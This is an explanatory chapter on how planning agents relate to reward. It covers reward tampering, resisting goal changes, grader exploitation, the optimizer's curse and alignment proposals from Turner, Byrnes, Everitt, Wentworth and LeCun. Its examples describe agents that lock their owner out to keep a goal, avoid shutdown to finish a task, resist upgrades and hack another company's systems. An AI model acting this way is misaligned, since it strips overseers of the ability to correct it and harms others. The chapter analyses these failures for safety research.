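Most of the agents described so far learned from rewards, and people often say that such agents try to maximise their reward. For a planner, this could mean three things. It could choose the plan that it expects to bring the highest reward signal, meaning the numbers it will actually receive. It could choose the plan whose predicted states have the highest total reward according to its reward model. Or it could choose the plan that leads to the highest learned value.

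Suppose a program in the delivery building checks where each parcel ends up and shows that room's worth on a counter. The counter reading is the robot's reward signal. Room B is still worth nothing, but it now contains a service panel that can set the counter to 100. The table shows where three planners would take a parcel. The last column describes a building without the panel, where deliveries to A no longer earn any reward. The robots have this information, but nobody has updated their stored values.

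| What the planner maximises | Ordinary day | Panel available in B | A has become worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted counter reading | goes to A | goes to B | goes to D |
| Reward model's score for the predicted room | goes to A | goes to A | goes to D |
| Stored value of the next junction | goes to A | goes to A | turns left, towards A |

Whether predicting the counter differs from scoring the room depends on what the reward model has learned. Here it learned only from ordinary deliveries, and it scores a state by the parcel's location. If the robot had once used the panel in training, the model would have had to fit a reading of 100. It might then give a high score to any state in which the robot has used the panel, and the robot would go to B.

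### What reward does in training

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. The essay analyses model-free training, in which an algorithm such as REINFORCE adjusts a policy directly. In this kind of training, as with the reactive delivery robot, a reward's only role is to change the policy, and nothing in the changed policy refers to the counter.

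One reply is that training will strengthen reward tampering because it earns a lot of reward. This can happen. Suppose the untrained robot enters room B by chance and sets the counter to 100. With a step size of 0.1, as before, its preference for left rises from 0 to 5 and its preference for right falls from 0 to −5. After this one accident, the probability of turning left has gone from 50% to more than 99.99%.

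But the robot has to find the panel by chance first, and it may then learn only to visit this panel, not to seek reward in general. The reply is stronger for an agent that already understands where its rewards come from, because training could then favour a policy that explicitly aims at them. Turner's argument is good evidence that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the training algorithm alone, but it doesn't rule out that training sometimes produces it.

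Turner allowed one clear exception, AIXI, an idealised planner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI would maximise reward because it would search for the actions with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it.

### The dispute over AlphaZero

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, objected that Turner's argument was about model-free training and treated planning agents as a footnote. Gwern thought planning agents were the most important case because humans plan and search, and advanced AI systems presumably will too.

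Turner replied that the essay had analysed only model-free training but that its lesson also applied to AlphaZero. The value network that scores most positions in AlphaZero's search learned from wins and losses, but it could have learned to give high scores for something that merely accompanied winning in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner would call a planner reward-driven only if most of its optimisation came from searching on the reward itself, and pointed out that AlphaZero still played extremely well without search.

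Gwern answered that the search corrects the network's errors. As the tree grows, more of its branches reach the end of the game, where the rules give the true result, and in the limit the network's estimates no longer matter. On this view the network is a cache, which saves the search some work without changing what it computes. Gwern also pointed out that such programs give up pieces or territory to make the win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. This makes sense for a program that maximises its chance of winning, but not for one that values captured pieces.

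The style of play is good evidence that these programs aim at winning. The argument about the limit of search is weaker, because no real search comes near that limit. In most positions AlphaZero's choice therefore depends on the network, and only further training can correct the network's errors. For MuZero the argument fails even in principle, because its search doesn't use the rules of the game. A larger search tree would bring its play closer to what its own model predicts is best, and the model may be wrong.

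Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, similarly argues that planners in general usually score the futures they imagine with a learned value function, not the external reward function. He thinks this would be unavoidable in a very capable AI. Suppose it had a vague idea for a new kind of microscope and had to decide whether to pursue it. It is hard to see how anyone could write a reward function that scores a half-formed idea, but a learned value function could do so. Byrnes also doubts that learned values would always converge on the true rewards, because the world changes, there are too many possible actions to try them all, and some actions can't be undone.

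We can't learn from chess or Go whether a planner would tamper with its reward, because no legal move changes how the game is scored. In AlphaZero's simulations, winning and receiving +1 are the same event. AlphaZero gets the +1 by applying the rules to a predicted final position, so it is more like the robot that scores predicted rooms than the one that predicts the counter. Even if Gwern is right that AlphaZero optimises its reward, it doesn't follow that a similar planner would go to room B to use the panel.

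### Reward as an editor of desires

Byrnes gives a fuller account in the 2021 essay *My AGI Threat Model*, which describes a hypothetical advanced AI with a design similar to MuZero's. Its world model, value function and planner all keep learning after deployment. The value function takes its inputs from the world model, so it assigns values to concepts. The reward function's inputs are whatever its programmer has connected to it, such as a camera image or a button.

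Each function can evaluate things that the other can't, because their inputs differ. A person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, although no innate reward mechanism evaluates it. Conversely, a pattern of sights and sounds might be very rewarding to someone who has never conceived of it, but they can't want it or plan to bring it about until they have a concept for it.

In Byrnes's account, the reward system occasionally changes the agent's desires from the outside. Suppose the agent assigns 10 points to an outcome, but the outcome earns −5 when it happens. The reward system then lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. It follows crude rules and has no access to what the agent's concepts mean. Over time, these changes tend to bring the agent's desires into line with reward. But at any given moment, the planner pursues its current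 desires rather than the reward that shaped them.

Byrnes expects the learned values to be wrong about future reward for several reasons. One is that rewards are ambiguous. If an AI loses points whenever somebody catches it lying, it could learn to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught. A desire for the reward signal itself also fits any history of rewards. The CoinRun critic showed this ambiguity when it learned to value the end wall instead of the coin.

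An agent will also attach value to the wrong concept if it misunderstands why it received a reward. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies on a date and took them for love when she was coming down with flu.

Rewards may also produce conflicting desires. Byrnes likes candy but wants to be healthy. When his craving is weak, he can act on his desire for health and throw all the candy away. Similarly, if designers intend an AI to balance several motives, one might end up suppressing the others, and it could be hard to predict which one.

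Finally, an agent that understands its own training can interfere with it. People do this when they put their phone across the room to protect a current goal from the later temptation to check Facebook. A planner that expects later rewards to change its desires has a similar reason to control which rewards it receives.

A planner of this kind may or may not come to pursue reward. If it is representing the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrives, it will assign a higher value to the signal, but also to anything else it is representing at the time. Researchers often call the pursuit of one's own reward signal wireheading. Byrnes suggests that nearly everyone has a weak drive towards it, in that people want to feel good but also care about other things. He thinks an AI's drive is more likely to be weak than strong.

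This account relies heavily on an analogy with the human brain, and it fits best if an agent's values keep changing during use. The values of a language model with fixed weights no longer change in this way after deployment, although the ambiguity and the misplaced credit could still have affected its training. Byrnes still held the same basic view in a 2025 reply to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI may well have more in common with MuZero than with language models, but argues that nobody yet knows what reward function would give such an agent acceptable motives.

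### A robot that can set its own counter

Using the service panel in room B is an example of reward tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use this term in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. If a programmer mistakenly gave room B a worth of 10, a robot that went there would be exploiting a bad reward function, which isn't tampering.

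In some versions of a Super Mario game, a particular sequence of moves lets the player run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode did this so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep.

Whether a planner has a reason to tamper depends on a small detail of how it scores its plans. Let Sₜ be the state at time t and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time, which for the delivery robot means the list of room worths and any change made at the panel. A planner that predicts its reward signal at time k maximises

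R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

Using the panel changes the later settings and so raises this sum. The alternative is to score every predicted state with the present settings:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Later settings no longer appear in the sum, so a later reading of 100 adds nothing to it. The robot can predict that using the panel would produce that reading and still have no reason to use it. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, a design for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

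### When a planner resists a change of goal

Scoring plans with the present reward function removes the reason to tamper with the counter, but it can create a reason to stop the owner from changing the list. Suppose the robot has time for ten deliveries. After five of them, at noon, the owner will change the list so that room B is worth 4 and every other room is worth 0. In the morning, the robot could lock the owner out of the control room, or it could use the panel to set the counter to 100 for the rest of the day. Either would take as long as one delivery. Three planners would score these plans as follows:

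| How the planner scores its plans | Accept the new list | Lock the owner out | Set the counter to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By predicted counter readings | 40 | 36 | 900 |
| By the present list, expecting to follow the new list after noon | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| By the present list, as if it would keep following that list | 40 | 36 | 36 |

The planner that predicts counter readings doesn't favor any particular list. It would use the panel if it were available. Otherwise it would accept the new list, because afternoon deliveries to B would earn as much as deliveries to A do now. If the best room on the new list were worth only 3, accepting the list would score 35, and the robot would lock the door.

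The planner that expects to follow the new list predicts an afternoon of deliveries to B, which are worth nothing under its present list. It therefore gives up one delivery to lock the door and keep the owner out. The last planner is designed to assume, wrongly, that it will keep delivering to A all day, so by its own predictions it gains nothing from locking the door. At noon the new list becomes its present list, and it starts delivering to B, as the owner intended.

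Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same designs in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. Meeting the user corrects the reward function, and the agent can also change its settings by stepping on certain squares. An agent that maximises its reward signal sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both. An agent that uses its current reward function and accounts for later changes to it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores the effect of later changes doesn't avoid the user and gathers diamonds.

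Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents would generally try to preserve their utility functions. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved that an agent never chooses to change its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement according to its current utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares agents that can change their future policy directly with agents that can change their future utility function. The consequences are mostly similar, but some pitfalls arise only when the utility function can change.

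These results apply to ideal planners and depend on how the agent evaluates its future. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that takes later changes to its reward function into account has no reason to influence that function except to preserve it, but only under three conditions. The reward function must not affect the world directly, must not carry information about how the world will change, and must score states regardless of what the reward function will later be. If other people could read the robot's list, for example, the robot might change it to persuade them to cooperate. If the owner's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, the robot might make the change just to see the reaction.

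An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function needs fewer conditions, and it looks like the better design for anyone who wants to keep correcting the agent. But it has no reason to protect that function against accidents or a malicious intruder. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some standard algorithms may already differ in this way. Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes, because it evaluates each action as if the agent will always choose the action its current values rank highest. Some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may take later changes into account.

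Another approach is to treat the reward function as something the agent has to learn. The robot would try to satisfy the owner's true preferences, using the numbers on its present list as evidence about them rather than maximising those numbers. It would then have a reason to seek out corrections. In the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's information is trustworthy.

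An agent that seeks information may do so by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user. If the designer is wrong about how a person's instructions relate to what that person wants, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

### Scoring beliefs instead of camera images

Even a planner that evaluates future outcomes with its present reward function can score highly without achieving the intended goal. Suppose the delivery robot's reward function uses the camera image to determine whether a parcel has reached room A. The robot could tape a photograph of the delivered parcel to its lens, and its present reward function would give the resulting images a high score.

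Hibbard proposed applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead. A robot that has just taped a photograph to its lens would still believe the parcel was in its arms. Everitt and colleagues point out that this approach works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the observations contain enough information to form them.

Computing reward from the agent's beliefs also makes the goal depend on the format of those beliefs. Suppose one world model represents 90% confidence that the parcel is in A as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number will now favour the opposite outcome, although nothing in the building has changed. A planner that foresees this may have a reason to preserve its world model as well as its reward function, and so to resist an upgrade that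 would improve its predictions. Changing the reward function along with the world model could keep the goal the same, but this requires a way to translate between the two models.

### When the world model changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how this translation can fail. An ontology here is the set of things and states that an agent's world model contains. Suppose an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the definition may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan until it works out what its goal means in the new model.

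De Blanc tested a possible solution on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost cell. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The method looks for two tables. One gives, for each new cell, the probability that it corresponds to each old cell, and the other translates in the opposite direction. A good pair of tables lets either model stand in for the other. For example, translating a new cell into the old model, predicting the effect of a move there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the move directly in the new model. The two models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see. A program started from random tables and adjusted them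 step by step to reduce the total disagreement. It found several solutions, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs.

The table below shows the result, with rounded probabilities. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, which is to stand in the third cell of the old corridor.

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was old cell 3 |
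|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the intuitive result and sends the agent to the new right end. For the other goal, it sends the agent to new cell 4, which is correct if the programmer meant "next to the right end" but wrong if the programmer meant "third from the left". Both descriptions referred to the same cell in the old model, so the programmer didn't have to choose between them, and the old goal doesn't specify which one was meant. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models.

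Current planners have a simple version of this problem. If a reward model or value function takes its input from a learned encoder, its outputs will generally become meaningless when engineers replace that encoder. V-JEPA 2-AC can recover easily because its user can encode the goal photograph again with the new encoder. TD-MPC2 has no goal photograph, so it would need retraining on rewards. The problem is harder when an agent revises its own concepts while working. Byrnes imagines an AI whose goal is to do what its programmer wants. It first thinks of the programmer as a single rational agent, then learns that the programmer's wishes conflict, vary with context and arise from a brain made of neurons. At that point, it is no longer clear what the goal refers to.

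Defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, as AIXI does with its reward channel, avoids such a crisis because the possible inputs stay the same however much the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent might manipulate. For the delivery robot, the goal "make the counter read a high number" would still make sense after any revision of its map, but it would send the robot to the panel in B. The goal "put the parcel in the most valuable room" gives the robot no reason to use the panel, but it only works if the robot still has a suitable concept of a room.

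### What a concept points to

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that a similar difficulty arises when an AI tries to learn what a person wants, even if neither of them ever revises their model of the world. People care mostly about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether someone else is happy, and these things are latent variables in a world model. Wentworth wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him, so an AI that only improved his impression of them would not give him what he wants.

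His main example is an AI that shows a person pictures of different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide takes place in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as an otherwise similar one without the genocide. If some pictures show mass graves, perhaps in news reports, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may learn only to keep mass killings out of the news.

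Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because people can't predict all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their world model at all. Someone who lived before modern science, for example, could not have thought about genetic engineering. Watching what the person does won't reveal everything they care about either. People may care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their choices would give no evidence of it.

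An AI pursuing a person's goal has to score outcomes using concepts from that person's world model. If it adopts the person's model, it also adopts their mistaken predictions. If it uses its own more accurate model, the concepts in the person's goal may have no counterpart there. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, those concepts correspond to, and what it means for them to correspond.

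This seems more manageable for some concepts than for others. Trees share many features, so examining one gives information about others, and even an AI that represents the world very differently would have reason to notice the pattern. At the other extreme, Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, a more accurate world model won't help the AI find them, and it would still have to decide what, if anything, to do for that person instead.

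## Should designers specify goals through the evaluation function?

The evaluation function is the obvious place to put a planner's goal. If the owner of the delivery building wants parcels in a different room, an engineer can edit the list of rooms and leave the map alone. The engineer can also test the list before the robot moves by checking how it scores imagined outcomes, such as a parcel in room B or a parcel dropped on the stairs. A reactive policy doesn't allow this test, so the engineer has to guess which situations might lead it to drop a parcel and test it in those.

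Keeping the scores separate from the world model also lets developers train the model before choosing a goal, as V-JEPA 2-AC's developers did. If new scores turn out to be bad, an engineer can restore the old ones without affecting what the agent knows about doors and corridors. These advantages shrink when a planner relies on learned values or a learned policy, since both still reflect the old goal.

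Yann LeCun wants to build agents around a separate scoring component, while John Wentworth hopes to find something equivalent inside networks that weren't designed to have one.

### LeCun's cost module

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines an agent with six modules. Perception estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, an actor proposes sequences of actions, a short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. The cost module turns a state into a single number that represents the agent's discomfort, which the agent tries to keep low over the long run.

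Part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired. It measures immediate discomfort, for example from damage to the agent or from breaking a rule that its programmers wrote. The other part is a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost and so works like a value function with the sign reversed. In slides from April of that year, LeCun (2022) shows both parts as sets of separate terms, so the cost of a state s is roughly

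cost(s) = IC₁(s) + IC₂(s) + … + TC₁(s) + TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms are hard-wired. The TC terms belong to the critic, which can also represent subgoals.

LeCun's position paper from the same year suggests what the hard-wired terms might measure. The passages collected in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) mention pain, hunger, curiosity, a drive that gets a legged robot to stand up, and pleasure at human company and at the joy of people nearby. LeCun's paper also requires that neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost, so that the agent's behaviour can't drift.

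Making the intrinsic cost immutable removes part of the appeal of a separate component, because nobody can correct a mistake in the cost while the agent is running, though its makers could presumably install a different cost in the next version. The protection is also incomplete, because in the paper's design the configurator can modulate the intrinsic cost. If it can turn a term down to zero, that is equivalent to deleting the term, and the configurator would need as much protection as the cost itself.

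LeCun's *World Models* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, presents a simpler design. A task cost scores the final predicted state, guardrail costs score the states along the way, and the agent searches for actions that accomplish the task while respecting the guardrails. LeCun recommends giving up reinforcement learning in favour of model predictive control, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. The scoring therefore still has a learned part, the critic.

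Suppose a cleaner is working in the left corridor of the delivery building, and an engineer adds a guardrail cost of w for driving past the cleaner. Room A now scores 4 − w and room D still scores 3, so the robot avoids the cleaner if w is more than 1. If the owner later raises A's worth to 10, w has to be more than 7. A guardrail that rules out every plan that passes the cleaner wouldn't need this adjustment, but it could leave the robot with no permitted route. Both kinds of guardrail fail if the world model doesn't predict that the cleaner will be there. The slides describe guardrails both as costs and as constraints, but don't explain how to write one.

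In LeCun's example of planning at several levels, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris and produces the subgoal of reaching the airport. The level below minimises the distance to the airport and produces the subgoals of going down to the street and taking a taxi. A designer would write only the top-level objective, so anyone checking the agent's goals would also need to examine the subgoals it generates.

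The 2022 slides include another complication, a policy module that learns to copy the planner's best actions. Like the agents that Labiosa and Hanna trained, an agent with this module could act without planning in familiar situations. But whenever it did so, changing the cost module or adding a guardrail would have no effect until the policy had learned from new plans.

In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says that such systems would be controllable and safe by design, whereas language models depend on fine-tuning. The claim has some merit, because a planner whose program always picks the lowest-cost plan can't overlook a term in its cost, while some of the trading agents that Menon and colleagues tested kept following a goal after it no longer appeared in their instructions. But such a planner is controllable only in the sense that its costs determine which plan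 it picks, and whether it is safe depends on what those costs are.

### Redirecting a search that training produced

Most trained networks have no cost module to edit. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes finding the nearest equivalent inside them. The proposal assumes that a network contains a general-purpose search process with a changeable target, and that the network's concepts correspond reasonably well to human ones. With good enough tools for reading the network, an engineer would find the search process and the concept that matches the intended goal, then make that concept the target of the search.

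Redirecting a network's search, if it worked, would let designers replace the goal that training produced with the one they wanted. For example, an engineer could make a maze agent that had learned to seek red objects search for doors instead. Someone would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in a network's concepts than "human values". He also expects that engineers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

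*The Pointer Resolution Problem* questions whether designers can find the concept in the network. A network may represent the things people care about only vaguely, even if its concepts broadly resemble human ones.

Rohin Shah, in a discussion below Wentworth's essay, doubts the assumption about search. He argues that comparing huge numbers of plans takes a lot of computation, and training favours methods that need less. A network might compare ten plans, or a million, but then its behaviour would depend mostly on how it came up with them. Even the search method A* relies on a heuristic, an estimate of how far each position is from the goal, so redirecting the search would require changing the heuristic too.

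Wentworth replies that a program can generate heuristics automatically by simplifying the problem. For example, if it ignores the walls of a maze, it can estimate the distance to a goal three squares across and four squares up as the straight-line distance, 5. The same formula works for any other goal in the maze. Another commenter offers the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its heuristics and tables of solved endgames are about winning, so they would be little help to someone who wanted it to have as many pawns as possible.

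Systems differ in how easily their goals can be changed. V-JEPA 2-AC can be given a new goal photograph without any other change. If AlphaZero's search were given a new goal, its value network and policy would still steer it towards the old one. The Sokoban network is in between, because its targets would be easier to change than the way it builds routes.

Wentworth also notes that people pursue many unfamiliar goals at short notice. One acquaintance's job had included finding housing for 13 people in two days and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. This is good evidence that a general-purpose search can exist, but not that an engineer could isolate its target. Shah asked whether good enough tools could redirect an adult human. Wentworth expected that they could, but thought the resulting person would pursue a single goal in a way that normal people don't. Shah eventually accepted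 that a trained network could have the structure Wentworth described, but still expected search to play a smaller role in practice.

### What to write in it

LeCun's module and Wentworth's redirected search each provide a place for a goal. Byrnes argues that nobody knows what to put there. He accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only after somebody solves the open technical problem of writing an intrinsic cost that gives us good reason to expect that outcome.

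The argument begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, which can each give an AI reasons to want control over its circumstances. Suppose an AI's intrinsic cost rises when its battery is low. If it predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them or, better still, to arrange a power supply that doesn't depend on them. Designers may be unable to leave out curiosity, because it may be necessary for learning. Even leaving out all three drives wouldn't be enough, because useful goals have the same side effect. An AI that wants to design a better solar cell has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then finish the design.

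LeCun's social drives are supposed to counteract this. The paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes works out one way to build them. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot is in company, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. Each frame's score is a weighted average of these ratings, with a negative weight on pain. Engineers train a network to predict this score, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

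An AI could get a nearly perfect score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes doesn't claim that it would necessarily do this, but he argues that two learned components would have to judge the plan correctly, and neither was trained on anything like it. The frozen network has to generalise from the frames that people rated, and the critic from the costs it has observed. A planner makes this harder because it searches for plans that these components rate highly, including those they rate highly by mistake. In a milder example, an AI that enjoys films of happy people starts to edit its own, and discovers that certain odd textures produce enormous scores.

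This is a strong argument against the particular drives in LeCun's paper. It doesn't rule out an adequate cost function, and Byrnes doesn't think it does, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others. The argument's strength also depends on how many things the agent can do. A robot arm that compares small movements by how closely their results would match a photograph has few ways to exploit its score.

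*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) replies directly to Byrnes and adds an "altruism controller" to LeCun's design. The controller learns how much social and self-interested costs usually contribute to each kind of plan. For instance, saving power might normally dominate the plan for an arm movement, while people's happiness dominates the plan for a day. If self-interested costs play an unusually large part in a plan, the controller makes the agent reconsider it.

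According to the reply, the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. A more basic problem is that a controller that checks for too much self-interest would not flag the heroin plan, which scores well on the *social* costs, unless it recognised the situation as new. The reply makes other suggestions, including components that judge a plan's ethics and reasoning. A commenter tried to imagine the code for these and had no idea how to write it, even if only one person's opinion counted.

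LeCun's answer is mainly about engineering. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compared AI with aircraft, which became safe through careful design and regulation. The comparison seems reasonable for agents whose failures are small enough to learn from. It is less reassuring for an agent that could invent new technology, because its most important plans would be unlike anything its designers had tested.

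The disagreement came up again after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents, and says the agents did exactly what people had asked. If he is right, the agents followed a goal that didn't rule out breaking into another company's systems, which is the kind of omission Byrnes expects in a hand-written cost. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the incident by limiting what the agents could do, but they wouldn't have corrected the goal.

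### How search magnifies scoring errors

Suppose a planner compares several plans that are all worth exactly 0, and its evaluation function makes a random error on each, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The function is right on average, but the planner chooses the plan with the highest score, which here is the one with the largest error in its favour. The highest score averages about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000, but the chosen plan is still worth 0.

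James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Here it only causes disappointment, since no other plan would have been better. A more realistic case is one where the plans really do differ. Suppose their true worth also follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors. The average worth of a plan with a given score is then

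expected worth = score × variance of worth / (variance of worth + variance of errors)

If the plans' true values and the errors in their scores both have a variance of 1, a plan's expected true value is half its score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. The planner therefore overrates its choice by 2.3 on average, but still does much better than choosing at random, which would average 0. Searching more plans continues to raise the true value of the chosen plan, but by less than it raises the score. If the errors are three times as large, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average score of 10.2 and an average true value of only 1.0.

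Rare, very large errors have a different effect. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a loophole that gives it a score of 100 even though it is worth nothing, and the evaluation function scores every other plan correctly. The planner will choose such a plan as soon as its search includes one.

| Plans compared | Best score if all plans are worth 0 | Best score if worth varies | Worth of that plan | Worth of the chosen plan with loopholes |
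|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The last column rises, then falls as the search becomes more likely to find a loophole. The chance of finding one is about 10% with 100 plans, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. If the loophole also did damage, the larger searches would be worse than choosing at random. Yet on random plans, this function is far more accurate than the one with bell-curve errors, because it is exactly right 99.9% of the time. An engineer who tested it on 100 random outcomes would probably find nothing wrong.

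The same thing happens more gradually whenever errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve. If they are also much more common than extremely good plans, a very high score is probably the result of an error.

One remedy is to discount a score more when its errors tend to be larger. Suppose plan X scores 3 and its errors have a standard deviation of 1, while plan Y scores 4 and its errors have a standard deviation of 3. By the formula above, X is worth 1.5 on average and Y only 0.4, so the planner should choose X. Smith and Winkler recommended a correction of this kind. But the correction requires an estimate of how large the errors are for each sort of plan, and a wide search will also find plans for which that estimate is wrong.

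Errors in the world model can do the same harm. If the delivery robot's map shows a shortcut through a wall, routes that use it will look better than they are, and the robot will tend to choose them. Replanning after each step doesn't help if the first step is irreversible.

### An experiment with a learned score

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a search relies on an imperfect learned score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they treated a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its judgements. A language model then wrote n answers to a prompt, and a program kept the one the proxy scored highest. This method, best-of-n sampling, searches over finished answers without a world model, but it depends on its scorer as a planner does.

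As n increased, the proxy's score for the chosen answer kept rising. The true score rose at first, then levelled off, and with weaker proxies it fell. Larger proxies and proxies with more training data held up better. A simple formula fitted the true score's improvement over a single answer:

improvement = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α and β are numbers that depend on the proxy, and d measures how far the search has moved from the language model's ordinary answers. The improvement is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β.

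Because d grows so slowly with n, the improvement shrinks only gradually when the search goes past the best n. If a proxy works best with 100 answers, the formula implies that choosing from 10,000 would still keep about three quarters of the improvement, and that losing all of it would take roughly five million. These errors were therefore much milder than the loopholes in the table, probably in part because the answers came from an ordinary language model and most were already sensible. A similar problem with too much search may explain why searching more widely cancelled the gain for one of the Seer agents.

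A reactive policy doesn't compare scores when it acts, but reinforcement learning does something similar during training. It tries many behaviours and strengthens the ones that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Gao and colleagues also trained policies against their proxies, and the true score again rose and then fell. In an extreme example, the delivery robot found the service panel by chance and afterwards turned left almost every time.

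If the score is faulty, a trained policy can exploit it only in ways that its training found, or that generalise from those, so developers have some chance of noticing the problem before release. A planner keeps searching after release, and may find an exploit on the first day it has access to a new tool. However, an engineer who discovers the fault can correct the score in the planner straight away, while the policy needs retraining.

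### Turner's argument against optimising a grader

Alex Turner thinks the problem is more fundamental than errors in the score. In 2022 he argued against building an agent whose main aim is to find plans that a grader rates highly, whether the grader is a person, a reward model or a mathematical function. The planner in the calculation picks overrated plans by accident, but such an agent would look for them, because a plan that fools the grader achieves its aim.

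In Turner's example, a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about doing those things, or about doing whatever *she would rate* as those things. The two versions of the son differ little at first. Then the second learns more about how his mother judges things. She has a crush on the gym teacher, and his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym, so he spends more time there. When he is clever enough, he works out that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of ten million, where the usual rating is 8 or 9, so he has every reason to draw it. The first son could make the same discovery and not care, because drawing scribbles isn't working hard.

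The boy finds an input for which his mother's judgement, as he models it, gives an absurd answer. This differs from the delivery robot's reward tampering at its service panel because he doesn't interfere with his mother or with any counter.

Turner adds that a grader for a simple goal, such as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, seems just as open to exploitation as a grader for human values if a very intelligent agent searches a large enough set of plans for those the grader rates highly. He concludes that the design itself is at fault, because it makes one part of the system search for plans that exploit errors in another part, which is meant to resist exploitation.

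Turner's alternative is an agent whose values influence which plans it thinks of, as well as which it chooses. An agent that values diamonds might notice an easy way to change a plan to produce more of them, and do so. It could still compare a few plans and pick the one that seems best, as someone does when deciding how to spend the day with a brother, but a high rating would only be a by-product of its thinking. Turner expects such an agent to avoid thoughts that might trick it into a bad decision, because being tricked would mean fewer diamonds.

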